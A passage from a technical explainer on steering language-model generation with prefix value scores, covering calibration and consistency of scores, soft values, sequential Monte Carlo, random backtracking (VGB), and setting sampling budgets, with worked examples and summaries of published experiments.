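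The shift grows in proportion to length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. The last column below uses a normal approximation to estimate the share of texts one would have to replace to restore the correct distribution.

| Letters | Extra a's | Standard deviation | Share of texts to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 19% |
| 400 | 9.5 | 10 | 37% |
| 1,600 | 38 | 20 | 66% |
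| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 98% |

The score is never more than 10% wrong, however long the text gets. The average next score is always 5% too high, because half of the permitted next letters are a's. After an a, the current score is 10% too high, so the step ratio is 1.05 ÷ 1.1 = 0.955. After a b, the current score is exact, so the step ratio is 1.05. Each a therefore makes a text slightly too likely, and each b slightly too unlikely. A 400-letter text with 220 a's should be exactly as likely as one with 180, but it is 1.1^40, or about 45, times as likely.

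Every guided text still passes, because the scorer correctly gives 0 to any prefix containing a c, so the pass rate alone doesn't reveal the problem. But the texts are less varied than they should be. Texts with no more a's than b's should make up half of the generator's output, but at a length of 10,000 letters, each of them is at least 85,000 times too rare.

Rohatgi and colleagues also trained small networks to score prefixes in this task, to check that the problem didn't occur only with an error they had designed. The basic rule's output was further from the correct distribution than the output of a method that can backtrack, and the gap widened with length.

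Evidence from more realistic tasks is thinner. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes steering three language models in a simulated online shop using value estimates that ranked pairs of actions correctly about 80% of the time. Steering raised the reward for all three models but reduced looping only modestly. The paper suggests that repeated ranking errors over long sequences of actions may have cancelled some of the gains. That would fit the theory. However, wrong rankings are a cruder fault than a 10% error in scale and could do harm without compounding.

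### Scores that arrive one step late

The second example from Rohatgi and colleagues has no random or one-sided error. The base generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each position, and guidance should multiply the probability of each finished text by e (about 2.718) for every 1 it contains. With exact scores, the generator writes 1 with probability e ÷ (1 + e) = 0.73 at each position, or about 292 ones in a text of 400 letters.

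If the scores are delayed by one letter, each prefix receives the exact value of the prefix before it. The two candidates for the next letter then have identical scores, because they share the same previous prefix. The guided generator therefore writes 0 and 1 equally often, like the base generator, and ends up with about 200 ones.

This score is good by several of the earlier standards. It is never wrong by more than a factor of 2. It is calibrated in the general sense, because among prefixes with a given score, the tilt on the finished text averages that score. It also passes the stricter test that holds the whole history of scores fixed, so nobody could predict its next change from its past ones. It fails only the condition at each individual prefix. After a 1, the step ratio is 2e ÷ (1 + e) = 1.46, and after a 0 it is 0.54. The ratios contain all the information about each letter, but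 the rule divides it out.

Learned scores can change late when a position is hard to judge but a later one makes the answer obvious. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task like this, in which the value at many positions depends on whether a count is odd or even. Neural networks struggle to learn such patterns by gradient descent, but other positions in the text reveal the answer. Similarly, a scorer may miss a wrong substitution in a proof and lower its score only when an absurd equation appears a few lines later, after every available continuation already includes the mistake.

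Choosing among longer pieces of text reduces both problems. If the late scorer evaluates blocks of ten letters, it correctly guides nine letters out of ten. In the 10% example, only the last letter of each block affects the error, so the excess across 400 letters falls from 9.5 to about 1. Longer blocks require more sampling, though. Only one ten-letter block in 58 avoids c, so the program has to write many candidates to find an acceptable one.

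### Consistent scores for a slightly wrong target

Errors of the same size do far less harm if the scores are *consistent*, meaning that they satisfy the martingale condition at every prefix. Consistent scores are the exact values for the tilt defined by their own final scores, so guidance with them is exact for that tilt. The only error is the difference between that tilt and the intended one.

The formula makes this easy to see. All the step ratios are 1, so

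guided probability ÷ correct probability = (final score ÷ correct tilt) × (exact starting value ÷ starting score).

If no score is wrong by more than 10%, each of the two factors lies between 1/1.1 and 1.1, so no text's probability is wrong by more than a factor of 1.21. At most 9.5% of the texts would therefore need replacing. These bounds don't depend on the length of the text.

In the three-letter case, suppose the scorer's final score is 10% too high for passing texts that end in a, and the earlier scores are the correct averages of these final scores. Every earlier score is then 5% too high for all permitted candidates, so the guided generator writes a and b equally often until the last letter, where it writes a 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, the expected number of a's exceeds half by 0.024 instead of 9.5.

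Rohatgi and colleagues prove general bounds for both cases. Let κ (kappa) be the largest factor by which any score differs from its exact value, in either direction, and let H be the number of steps. Leaving aside small errors from the sampling procedure, the share of texts to replace is at most √(2 ln κ) for consistent scores and H × √(2 ln κ) for other scores. With κ = 1.1, the first bound is 0.44 at any length. The second exceeds 1 once there are three steps, so it is uninformative for texts of that length or longer. Both bounds describe the worst case, and the three-letter example degrades much more slowly than the second bound allows.

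Consistency moves errors to the final score rather than removing them, though. A consistent scorer could produce the same skewed output as in the 10% example if its final score for a passing text were 1.1 raised to the number of a's. That score would be wrong by a factor of about 190 million on a text with 200 a's, so the guarantee for scores within 10% wouldn't apply. The benefit is that the developer can now detect the error by comparing the final score with the judge's verdict. If the final score is the verdict itself, all of a consistent scorer's earlier scores must be correct too.

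Researchers have reported that implicit scores guide the choice of individual tokens better than explicitly trained scores. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that inconsistency explains the difference. Implicit scores come from the probability ratio of two language models and are always consistent, while an explicitly trained scorer has nothing built in that makes its scores consistent.

But *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports that explicit value models often guided generation better than implicit ones in experiments that traded off several objectives. The difference was clear in one trade-off where the tuned language model behind the implicit score had converged poorly, which made its scores noisy. The two findings are compatible because the guarantee for consistent scores depends on κ being small. If a tuned model's token probabilities are 1% off in the same direction for 500 tokens, the final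 ratio is wrong by a factor of 145. For a developer choosing between the two kinds of scorer, the tuned model's accuracy matters at least as much as the consistency it guarantees.

### Why a small average error isn't enough

The 10% examples assume a limit on the error at every prefix. Training gives a weaker assurance, usually a small average squared error on texts from the base generator. Rohatgi and colleagues construct three cases in which an average or additive error is tiny but the scores are useless. Each uses texts of zeros and ones, and a length of 40 is enough to show the problem.

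In the first case, only texts that begin with twenty zeros have any weight. One of these, with a secret second half, should make up half of the guided output, and the others should share the rest equally. The scorer is exact for the first twenty letters but then gives every continuation the same score, so it provides no information about the secret half. The base generator begins with twenty zeros only about once in a million texts. Averaged over the base generator's texts, the ratio of the exact value to the score exceeds 1 by less than one part in a million. Guided generation, however, always begins with twenty zeros, after which the scorer fails, so it writes the secret text about once in a million attempts rather than half the time.

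The second case concerns additive error, the difference between score and value. Only one text out of 2^40 passes. The scorer gives 0 to every prefix of up to twenty letters and exact values after that. Its error never exceeds one in a million, because the true values of those short prefixes are no larger than that. But where the true value is above 0, its ratio to the score is infinite, and a program would need on the order of a million attempts to find a prefix with a score above 0.

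Measuring the error relative to the starting value allows a partial remedy. If every score differs from its exact value by at most 10% of the starting value, the developer can add that maximum error to every score. With a pass rate of 0.001, that means adding 0.0001. No promising prefix then has a score of 0, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the adjusted scores meet the accuracy condition for one of their guarantees. That guarantee covers their backtracking method but not the basic rule, and the adjustment requires knowing roughly how hard the prompt is.

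The third case shows that a small average squared error on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors in ratios, does not guarantee good guidance either. The base generator almost always begins with 1. The correct guided output begins with 0 half of the time and then nearly always follows a secret sequence. The scorer gives every prefix that begins with 0 the high score that is correct only for the secret sequence. These errors are large, but the base generator rarely begins with 0 and the correct output rarely leaves the secret sequence, so the average squared error is small on both. Yet the scores contain no information about the secret sequence. To guide well, a scorer must recognise wrong continuations as well as right ones, and a good set of finished texts contains few wrong continuations.

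A condition that does catch all three failures requires both the ratio of the score to the exact value and the inverse of that ratio to average close to 1, at each length, over the texts that guidance should produce. The first average is easier to estimate than it sounds, because it equals the scorer's average score on the base generator's own prefixes of that length, divided by the exact starting value. In the third case this average is enormous, because the scorer gives very high scores to many prefixes that don't deserve them. The condition is enough only for backtracking, since the basic rule can amplify errors that the condition allows.

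Changing the training data can reduce the mismatch between the texts the scorer is trained on and those it scores in use. In *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the current guided generator writes the first part of each training text, and the base generator finishes it. The developer repeats this as the scorer improves, adding the new texts to the old.

### Averages of rewards and averages of exponentials

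A calibrated, consistent and accurate score can still steer generation wrongly if it is on the wrong scale. This happens when the developer wants to do something other than simply filter for texts that pass.

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly aims at a high reward without much drift from the base generator. Its objective is

average reward − b × drift,

where the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and b is its price. The best possible generator for this objective multiplies the base probability of each finished text by exp(reward ÷ b). That is the tilt, so the correct score for a prefix is the average of exp(reward ÷ b) over the base generator's completions, and this average must satisfy the martingale condition.

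The average reward also satisfies the condition, but the exponential of the average reward doesn't. In the toy case, if the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and b = 0.2, the tilt is exp(5) = 148.4 for a pass and 1 for a fail.

After A: 0.8 × 148.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 118.9

After B: 0.2 × 148.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 30.5

The generator should begin with A 80% of the time (118.9 ÷ 149.4). If the developer exponentiates the calibrated averages instead, the weights are exp(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 54.6 and exp(0.2 ÷ 0.2) = 2.7, and the generator begins with A 95% of the time.

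The second calculation is wrong because it ignores later guidance. If the base generator wrote the rest, a text beginning with B would pass only 20% of the time, and avoiding B would matter a lot. But with guidance to the end, 97% of texts that begin with B pass, compared with almost 100% of those that begin with A. B's remaining disadvantage is that getting its texts to pass requires more drift.

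The second calculation is the rule that Mudgal and colleagues use, with λ in place of 1 ÷ b. The rule is optimal for a single token when the base generator will write all the tokens after it. They acknowledge that this token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the objective for whole texts.

The exponential of an average is never higher than the average of the exponentials, and the gap widens with uncertainty. So with exact average rewards, the step ratios of the exponentiated scores are always at least 1, and they are largest where the outcome is most uncertain. The ratio is 118.9 ÷ 54.6 = 2.2 after A and 30.5 ÷ 2.7 = 11.2 after B. This kind of guidance is biased against drafts that could still turn out very well or very badly.

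The bias can be severe when the reward is a logarithm, as in Mudgal and colleagues' helpfulness experiments. Suppose half of a draft's completions have a 0.9 probability of being good and half have 0.001, and the reward is the logarithm of this probability. With λ = 1, the correct weight is the ordinary average, 0.45. Exponentiating the average logarithm instead gives √(0.9 × 0.001) = 0.03, one-fifteenth of the correct weight.

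### The soft value function

Researchers often convert the correct score back to the scale of rewards:

soft value = b × ln(average of exp(reward ÷ b)).

This *soft value* is the same exponential average that appeared with implicit scores. It is also the best result that any generator could achieve from the prefix, counting the average reward minus the price of the drift. That accounts for the two limits that *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes: the ordinary average when drift is very expensive, and the best reachable reward when drift is almost free. In the toy case:

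| b | Soft values after A and B | Correct probability of A | Probability from exponentiated averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 and 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.86 and 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 and 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 and 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.99999 |

When guidance is weak, the choice of scale hardly matters. As guidance becomes stronger, the correct probability of beginning with A levels off at 0.80, the share of passing texts that do so. The exponentiated averages instead push the generator towards always beginning with A.

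Pass-or-fail rewards don't require a different scorer. If p is the calibrated probability of a pass, the average of the exponential is 1 + p × (exp(1 ÷ b) − 1). This is linear in p, so it satisfies the martingale condition whenever p does. Zhou and colleagues point out that the developer can therefore use the same learned probability for every value of b, and change the strength of the guidance without retraining.

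For rewards on a numerical scale, the average reward alone isn't enough to determine a prefix's weight. In Rashid and colleagues' example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 equally often, and the other always leads to 4. The first has 3.7 times the weight of the second when b = 1, but the second has the larger weight when b = 5. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the scorer to predict the whole distribution of the final reward, divided into bins, and use it to calculate the average exponential of the reward.

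They found that their method solved more grade-school maths problems than two earlier methods that guide with average rewards, and drifted less from the base generator. But it also differed from those methods in its loss and in how it collected training texts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scale. In another test, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, Mudgal and colleagues' method did about as well as theirs.

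The same question comes up in image generation. In *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024) steer diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. They prove that the expected reward of the finished picture is a martingale over these steps. One of their methods weights candidate noises by the exponential of the estimated reward. They aim to raise the reward rather than sample from an exact tilt, so the mismatch in scale isn't a mistake for their purpose. This method worked best at a temperature near zero, where it takes the candidate with the highest estimated reward. A second method, which favours candidates above the average and reverses those below it, scored higher.

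The choice of scale also affects testing. In the toy case with b = 0.2, the soft value is 0.86 at the start and averages 0.82 after the first token. A branch test on soft values would therefore show a predictable fall, even though both figures are exact. The developer should convert each soft value to exp(soft value ÷ b) before calculating the step ratio.

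## Generation methods that correct for inconsistent scores

Guided generation produces a text too rarely by a factor equal to the product of its step ratios. To undo this distortion, the generator can record the ratios as it writes, weight each text by their product, and choose one of several texts with probability proportional to its weight.

In the three-letter example, where scores are 10% too high after every *a*, texts with many *a*'s get low weights and the bias cancels. The price is that some of the computation goes to waste. The *effective sample size* measures how much:

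effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

The effective size of a hundred texts is 100 if their weights are equal, and about 1 if one weight is huge compared with the rest. In this example, the effective size is about 40% of the number of texts written when each has 400 letters, 2.7% at 1,600 letters, and about one in 7 billion at 10,000 letters. Weighting only finished texts therefore fails for long outputs, so the methods below correct drafts while they are being written.

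### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* generates several drafts in parallel, which statisticians call *particles*. At each step, it extends every draft by one token, gives each draft a weight, and then *resamples*, drawing a new set of drafts from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights. Resampling tends to copy drafts with high weights and drop those with low weights.

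Zhao and colleagues brought learned prefix scores into this method for language models, under the name *twisted* sequential Monte Carlo. The program may choose the next token by any rule, called the *proposal*, because the weight corrects for it:

weight = (base probability ÷ proposal probability) × (new score ÷ current score).

If the base generator proposes the tokens, the first factor is 1 and the weight is new score ÷ current score. If the basic rule of guided generation proposes them, the proposal probability is base probability × new score ÷ (current score × step ratio), so the weight is the step ratio.

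With guided proposals, each update multiplies a draft's weight by the step ratio at the prefix the draft has just extended. If the scores are consistent, every weight stays at 1 and no draft displaces another. The last update can use the real verdict. If the program proposes the last token using only the scorer's estimate of the verdict, it then multiplies the weight by the verdict divided by that estimate.

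In the toy case with the filler token and the scorer that reacts one token late, guidance begins 500 of 1,000 drafts with A. The step ratio at the filler is 1.6 for those drafts and 0.4 for the rest, so the two groups have total weights of 800 and 200. After resampling, about 800 drafts begin with A, which is the correct share.

With fewer drafts the correction is incomplete, because two drafts that both begin with B can't produce a copy of A. If the program resamples only when the weights differ and outputs one draft at random, the chance that it begins with A is:

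| Drafts | Outputs that begin with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 16 | 79% |
| No limit | 80% |

An inconsistent score thus costs extra drafts, but it doesn't change the distribution that the method approaches as their number grows.

The weights also provide an estimate of how hard the prompt is. Multiplying the starting score by the average weight at each step gives an unbiased estimate of the exact starting value, however poor the intermediate scores are. With two drafts and the late scorer, the estimate is 0.8 with probability 1/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and 0.2 with probability 1/4, so its average is 0.5.

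### When resampling does harm

When the scorer's value at the filler does not depend on how the draft began, the step ratios cancel, so a single guided draft already begins with A 80% of the time. Resampling at the filler, where the ratio is 0.625 after A and 2.5 after B, mostly replaces A drafts with copies of B drafts. The next update can restore A only if an A draft has survived. With two drafts, the share that begins with A falls to 73%, so the correction makes the output worse.

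The usual remedy is to let weights accumulate, resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, as in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). With a threshold of half the number of drafts, the program never resamples the two drafts in this example. Their weights return to 1 at the next step, and the share returns to 80%. In the three-letter example, the same threshold would trigger resampling about every 300 letters.

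Resampling also makes the drafts less varied, which the weights don't reflect. Copied drafts share their beginnings, so a hundred finished drafts may descend from a few early ones. This matters mainly when someone wants many different answers rather than one.

### Tests on rare texts

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a deliberately rare target. A small story-writing model had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" into a story that a classifier gave a more than 99% probability of being toxic. Sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one.

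Weighting finished texts from the base generator generally found none. Resampling partial drafts from the base generator worked but needed many drafts. Guided proposals came close to the correct distribution with orders of magnitude fewer drafts, and adding resampling neither helped nor hurt. This is expected if the step ratios were close to 1, though the stories were also short.

They measured closeness with a check that developers can reuse if they have one sample from the correct distribution. An ordinary run estimates the starting value, and the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. In a run that always keeps the known sample during resampling, the logarithm is too high on average. The difference between these two averages is an upper bound on how far the method's output is from the correct distribution.

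### Particle methods for reasoning

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, applied the idea to mathematics. The base generator writes one solution step for each draft, a process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) scores the drafts, and the program resamples them. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems solved. Each method except the single answer had a budget of 64 solutions.

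| Generator | One answer | Weighted best of 64 | Tree search | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

With the larger Llama model, the tree search needed a budget of 128 to match the particle method's result with a budget of 8. The particle method also scored highest on the 2024 AIME, but its lead was only one or two problems out of 30.

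Puri and colleagues attribute the advantage to randomness. Tree search keeps the highest-scoring drafts, so a scoring error can guarantee that a good draft is discarded, while resampling usually keeps some lower-scoring drafts.

Their weights differ from the ones derived above because the program resamples in proportion to exp(current score) and never divides by the previous score. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2, one round favours A by a factor of exp(0.6) = 1.8. If the scores stay the same for ten rounds, the factor grows to about 400, although no new evidence has appeared. Dividing by the previous score would prevent this double counting. The results therefore show that random selection finds more right answers than these searches do, but not that the output has the distribution a developer would get by filtering the base generator's texts.

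### How many drafts are enough

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove bounds directly in terms of the step ratio. Suppose that it is never further from 1 than a factor of 1 + ε, in either direction, and that the score never changes by more than a factor of L in one step. Over T steps, plain guidance then gets at most a share 2Tε of its output wrong. Sequential Monte Carlo with base-generator proposals gets at most a share δ wrong if the number of drafts is at least

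L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) ÷ (2δ).

For 100 steps, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is 32,000 drafts with perfectly consistent scores, 58,000 with ε = 0.001 and 12 million with ε = 0.01. These figures are too pessimistic to use for planning, but they show how the number of drafts grows. It stays manageable as long as ε is no larger than about 1/T, and grows exponentially beyond that.

Zhu and Lu also show that no method that only samples from the base generator and looks up scores can avoid this in the worst case. Such a method may need on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) operations, or about 100 billion when ε = 0.1 and T = 400 steps.

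They also analyse a way to correct plain guidance that takes less computation, a *Metropolis–Hastings* step. The program keeps one finished guided text and writes another. Each text's weight is again the product of its step ratios. If the new text has the higher weight, it always replaces the old one; otherwise it does so with probability (new weight ÷ old weight). With the late scorer, a text from A has weight 1.6 and one from B has 0.4, so a new text from A always replaces one from B, and a new text from B replaces one from A a quarter of the time. The chance that the current text begins with A rises from 50% to 69%, 76% and 78% after one, two and three proposed replacements.

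Four texts therefore give 78% with this method, compared with 74% with sequential Monte Carlo. The remaining error shrinks by a constant factor with each additional text, whereas with parallel drafts it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to their number. But the texts must come one after another, and each comparison uses whole texts. When outputs are long and their weights vary widely, a text with an unusually high weight can go unreplaced for a long time.

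### Random backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues correct a single draft by letting the generator delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 to sample solutions to combinatorial problems. It works as follows:

1. Start with the empty prefix.
2. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the score of the new prefix. If the token finishes the text, use the real verdict as the score.
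3. Give the option of deleting the last token a weight equal to the current score. The empty prefix has no such option, and a finished text has no other.
4. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise choose one of the options in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the text is unfinished at the end, start again.

The weights of the next tokens add up to the current score times the step ratio. When the walk moves from an unfinished, non-empty prefix, it therefore deletes a token with probability 1 ÷ (1 + step ratio). With consistent scores, it is as likely to go back as forward. With the late scorer, the step ratio is 1.6 after A and 0.4 after B, so the walk goes back 38% of the time from A and 71% of the time from B. The low score after the filler comes too late to keep the walk from choosing B, but it makes the walk more likely to delete B afterward.

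The walk has the right long-run distribution because traffic balances on every link between neighbouring prefixes. Suppose the walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to its base probability times the total weight of its options. Moves from h to hx then occur at a rate proportional to

P(h) × P(x | h) × S(hx),

and moves from hx back to h at a rate proportional to P(hx) × S(hx). These are equal, since P(hx) = P(h) × P(x | h), so the proportions never change. At a finished text the only option is deletion, whose weight is the verdict. The walk therefore visits finished texts in proportion to base probability times verdict, which is the distribution that exact guidance would give. The intermediate scores affect only how long the walk takes and how much of its time it spends on unfinished drafts.

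That is why the verdict has to be exact. In the late-scorer example, the walk spends one-sixth of its time at finished texts, and 80% of that time at texts from A. If the scorer's estimate replaced the verdict, the walk would end up visiting finished texts in proportion to their base probability times that estimate, and running it longer would only reproduce the estimate's errors more closely.

### The guarantee and its price

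Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk quickly comes close to the correct distribution if every score is within a factor κ of its exact value and the verdicts are exact. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of moves needed grows as H² × κ⁴ for a text of H steps. The H² arises because the walk has an even chance of going back, and a walk with no preferred direction takes about H² moves to cover a distance of H.

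The walk ends at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8κH), so it may need about H restarts, which makes the total H³. According to the paper, making the walk stay longer at finished texts would reduce this to H².

The guarantee for VGB is compatible with the exponential lower bound from Zhu and Lu because the two rest on different assumptions. Their bound covers cases where step ratios of 1.1 multiply until an early score is wrong by an enormous factor. The guarantee for VGB excludes those cases by requiring every score to be roughly right. The three-letter example meets that requirement at any length, although its step ratios are never exactly 1.

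A weaker guarantee, called coverage, applies when the scores are accurate only on average over the texts guidance should produce and the method has no access to the real verdict. Except for a small share δ of the correct distribution, the method makes no text more than 48Hκ² ÷ δ times rarer than it should be. With H = 32 steps, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 18,600. The bound doesn't grow exponentially with length, but it still allows sampling to be very inaccurate.

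*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the stronger guarantee to models that fill in the positions of a text in any order. The guarantee still requires both scores within a factor κ and exact judgments of finished outputs.

### The bracket-matching experiment

For their main comparison, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on strings of balanced brackets, with 80% square brackets and 20% round ones. They gave it an unusual prefix of sixteen round brackets, which it rarely completed correctly. They trained the scorers, one for each length, on 10,000 completions of that prefix. Each method generated 3,000 completions without access to the real verdict.

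The version of VGB in this experiment stops at the first finished text, which saves time but can skew the output. In the late-scorer example, it would begin with A 73% of the time instead of 80%. A variant with *momentum* tends to keep moving in the same direction, so it wastes fewer moves going back and forth. The last three rows of the table use *block best-of-N*, the method Mudgal and colleagues tried, which keeps the best of several short blocks.

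| Method | Average steps | Accuracy | Distinct correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 17 | 0.028 | 43 |
| Plain guidance | 17 | 0.580 | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 0.932 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 0.964 | 120 |
| Best of 8, one token at a time | 136 | 0.975 | 18 |
| Best of 32, one token at a time | 544 | 0.926 | 1 |
| Best of 32, eight tokens at a time | 544 | 0.899 | 70 |

Best-of-8 had the highest accuracy but kept producing the same few strings, and best-of-32 produced a single correct string repeatedly. Backtracking raised accuracy without this loss of variety. The 393 steps are also on the order of 17² = 289, as theory suggests.

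If a reliable checker had been available, though, repeating plain guidance until an output passed would have produced a correct string in the fewest steps. At 17 steps per attempt and a pass rate of 0.58, this takes 29 steps on average, compared with about 607 for repeating the base generator.

The case for backtracking is stronger when the mix of outputs matters. In a second test, on twelve unusual prefixes, the methods used the real verdict for the last token, so every output was correct. Rohatgi and colleagues measured error by comparing where opening brackets appeared with where they should appear. VGB's error was lower than plain guidance's on all twelve prefixes, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. Repeating the base generator gives exactly the right mix, but it took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. The version with momentum had errors about as large as plain guidance's.

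Real language tasks gave smaller or less precise gains. When a 500-million-parameter model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths better than plain guidance did, but the two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object or the number of distinct outputs. In another task, the model had to write a sentence without the letter *e*, and the score checked the text so far for that letter. Plain guidance produced "two hamburgars" because, once it had started the word, it could avoid the *e* only by misspelling it. VGB let the generator go back and choose another word, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent.

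Backtracking can correct for an error only if later scores reveal it. In the Python task, VGB was more accurate than plain guidance when the scorer received the average of the model's internal states over all the tokens written so far, but not when it received only the state at the last token.

### Better sampling or better scores

A corrective sampler adds computation to every output, while a better scorer requires extra work only once, during training. A better scorer also helps the sampler. Reducing the largest error in the scores from a factor of 2 to 1.1 reduces κ⁴ from 16 to about 1.5, which makes the bound on VGB's moves about eleven times smaller.

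The choice of training loss can make a large difference by itself. Zhao and colleagues trained scorers with different losses, used each to guide the generation of single texts, and measured how far the results diverged from the correct distribution. On a version of the toxic-story task with a graded target, the divergence was 3.24 for FUDGE's direct training on final outcomes and 1.52 for a loss that enforces consistency between successive scores. A *contrastive* loss, which raises the scores of prefixes from the correct distribution and lowers those of prefixes that the current scores favour, gave 1.11. Across three tasks and both directions of the divergence, direct training did worst in five of the six comparisons. The models were small, and the ranking may not hold for large ones.

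When the final check is quick to run, as with a grammar checker or a small set of tests, the developer should try repeating plain guidance first. If the checker is reliable and any correct answer will do, that may be enough. If the outputs should keep the base generator's variety, sequential Monte Carlo and VGB can both use the final verdict to remove the scorer's bias. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, uses weighted drafts where the final judgment is an exact yes or no. Sequential Monte Carlo works well on hardware that can extend many drafts at once. VGB is a better fit when a late score reveals an early mistake that every surviving draft may share.

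When each check needs a person or a long simulation, the choice of method depends on how many checks each one needs. VGB with exact verdicts needs a check for every candidate last token it considers. Sequential Monte Carlo can use the scorer's estimate at the last token and then check each finished draft once, so sixteen drafts need at most sixteen checks. If even that is too many, it makes more sense to use the checks to label training data, where each verdict improves the scores for all later outputs.

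Without a final check, the samplers can only bring the output closer to the distribution defined by the scorer's own final score. This corrects for early scores that disagree with later ones, which is how VGB gained accuracy in the first bracket experiment. It can't correct a mistake in the final score, and more computation makes the output reflect that mistake more closely. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a method with the same limit. The method has no external scorer and favours drafts in which the generator has recently been confident about its next tokens. It bounds the weights so that copies of one draft can't replace all the others, but resampling by confidence can't correct errors the generator is confident about.

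## Pruning, stopping early and setting sampling budgets

Many developers want correct answers for less computation and don't need their outputs to follow a particular distribution. They use prefix scores to drop weak drafts, stop runs that are unlikely to succeed, or decide how many answers to sample. Some of these decisions depend only on which draft scores higher, while others depend on the score's actual value.

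### When the order is enough

A program that keeps the better of two drafts for the same prompt needs only their ranking. In the toy case, it makes the same choice whether the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.6. Park and colleagues point out that picking the best of several answers and searching over drafts therefore don't require calibrated scores. This is why Maystre and colleagues could save tokens with scores that were wrong as probabilities.

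A threshold depends on the scores' actual values, so a program that drops every draft below 0.5 drops B under the first pair of scores and keeps it under the second. Comparisons across prompts also need a common scale. If a scorer adds 0.3 to the score of every draft for one prompt, the ranking within that prompt stays the same, but a program that divides its computation among prompts will wrongly estimate how much that prompt needs.

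Recalibrating scores with an order-preserving curve can't fix a bad ranking. When Park and colleagues used the scorer ReasonEval-7B to pick the best of 64 answers from the generator R1-Llama-8B, the chosen answer was right on 53.0% of MATH problems, compared with 67.3% for a single random answer.

### How many answers to sample

If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n answers passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to at least a target C and taking logarithms gives

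n ≥ log(1 − C) ÷ log(1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and C = 0.99, the right-hand side is 12.9, so the program needs 13 samples. If the scorer estimates p as 0.9, the formula gives only 2 samples, and the real chance of a pass is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Scores that are exactly twice the true values work perfectly under the basic rule of guided generation, but here they would lead to 6 samples and an 88% chance of a pass.

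Park and colleagues used this formula to set a separate budget for each problem, with a target of 99% and a maximum of 64 samples. The calibrated scorer set the budget, and the original scorer then picked the answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and, in brackets, the share of the 64 samples used.

| Problems and generator | One answer | Always 64 | Budget from raw scores | Budget from calibrated scores |
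|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 (2%) | 46.2 (64%) |
| MATH, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 (2%) | 83.7 (23%) |
| MATH, R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 (2%) | 85.7 (31%) |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1 | 26.7 | 14.3 (2%) | 18.0 (96%) |

Two per cent of 64 is about one sample. The formula gives one sample only when the score is at least 0.99, so the raw scorer must have given almost every problem a score that high. It also set the same average budget for every generator, because its only input before any text exists is the problem. The AIME results are noisy, since each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 points. On AIME, Qwen-2.5-7B even scored higher with the calibrated budget (18.9%) than with 64 samples (11.7%).

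The formula assumes that the judge can recognise a correct answer among the samples. When ReasonEval judged samples from R1-Llama-8B, extra samples mostly gave it more chances to select a wrong answer. Accuracy was 63.4% with about five samples per problem and 53.0% with all 64.

Aiming for the same target on every problem also wastes samples on hopeless ones. At p = 0.001, a 99% chance of success would take about 4,600 samples, so the program uses its maximum of 64 for a 6% chance. Llama-3.2-1B used its full budget on every AIME problem and solved 1.7% of them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the program could instead give up on such problems or pass them to a stronger model. If the total budget is fixed, it is better to give the next sample to the problem where it most increases the chance of success. After n samples, one more adds p(1 − p)^n to that chance, which is small both for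 hopeless problems and for easy ones that have already had a few attempts.

### Why the budget needs a cautious score

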